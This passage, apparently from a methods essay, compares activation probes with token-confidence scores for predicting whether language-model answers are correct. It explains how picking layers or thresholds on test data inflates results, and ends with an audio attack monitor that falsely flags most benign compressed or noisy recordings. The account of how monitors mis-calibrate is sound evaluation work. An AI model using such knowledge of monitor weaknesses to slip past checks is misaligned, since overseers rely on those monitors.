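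*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sampled 32 solutions per question from four language models. On three benchmarks, probes for correctness had an average AUROC of 0.66 to 0.72 when comparing solutions to different questions, but 0.51 to 0.55 when comparing solutions to the same question. Some of the drop may come from training these probes on a mixture of questions. Training on pairs of solutions to the same question gave better rankings.

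Kirin ran a similar check on a model solving logic puzzles, using activations from the first 48 tokens of its reasoning. On 1,164 questions, the activations added 0.153 to the AUROC of token confidence. When Kirin added facts about each puzzle to the comparison, such as the length of the proof it required, the gain fell to 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109).

Question difficulty didn't fully explain the probe's results. In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe gave the right answer a higher score 74% of the time. But a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the question and the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so one could get much the same signal without using the network's internals.

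*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) compared attempts at the same programming problem. For one model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, against 0.838 for a confidence score based on token entropy. For another model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677 and the confidence score 0.703.

### Choices made on the test data

The probe's lead of 0.004 in the first of those comparisons is probably inflated. Miglani and colleagues measured the probe at many layers and reported the best result, without using separate data to choose the layer, and the comparison covered only 19 problems. Choosing the best of many noisy results can make even a useless signal look good. If 30 layers all had a true AUROC of 0.5 and independent estimates with a standard error of 0.07, the highest estimate would average about 0.64. The real effect is smaller because neighbouring layers give similar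 estimates, but a confidence score with no layer to choose isn't inflated in this way at all.

Choosing a threshold on the test data causes the same problem. Suppose a developer wants an error rate of at most 2% and uses the test labels to find the lowest threshold that achieves it. This favours a threshold that let through few errors in that sample by chance, so the error rate on new data will tend to be higher. Choosing the threshold on separate data prevents this, as long as no question contributes answers to both sets. Kirin reports that related examples in the training and test data had inflated some of his earlier results.

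The separate data must also resemble the data the system will process in use. The audio audit included an internal monitor for attacks, with a threshold chosen on untouched recordings. The monitor separated attacked recordings from untouched ones with an AUROC of 0.987, but at that threshold it falsely flagged 73% of harmless recordings that had been compressed, resampled or mixed with faint noise.
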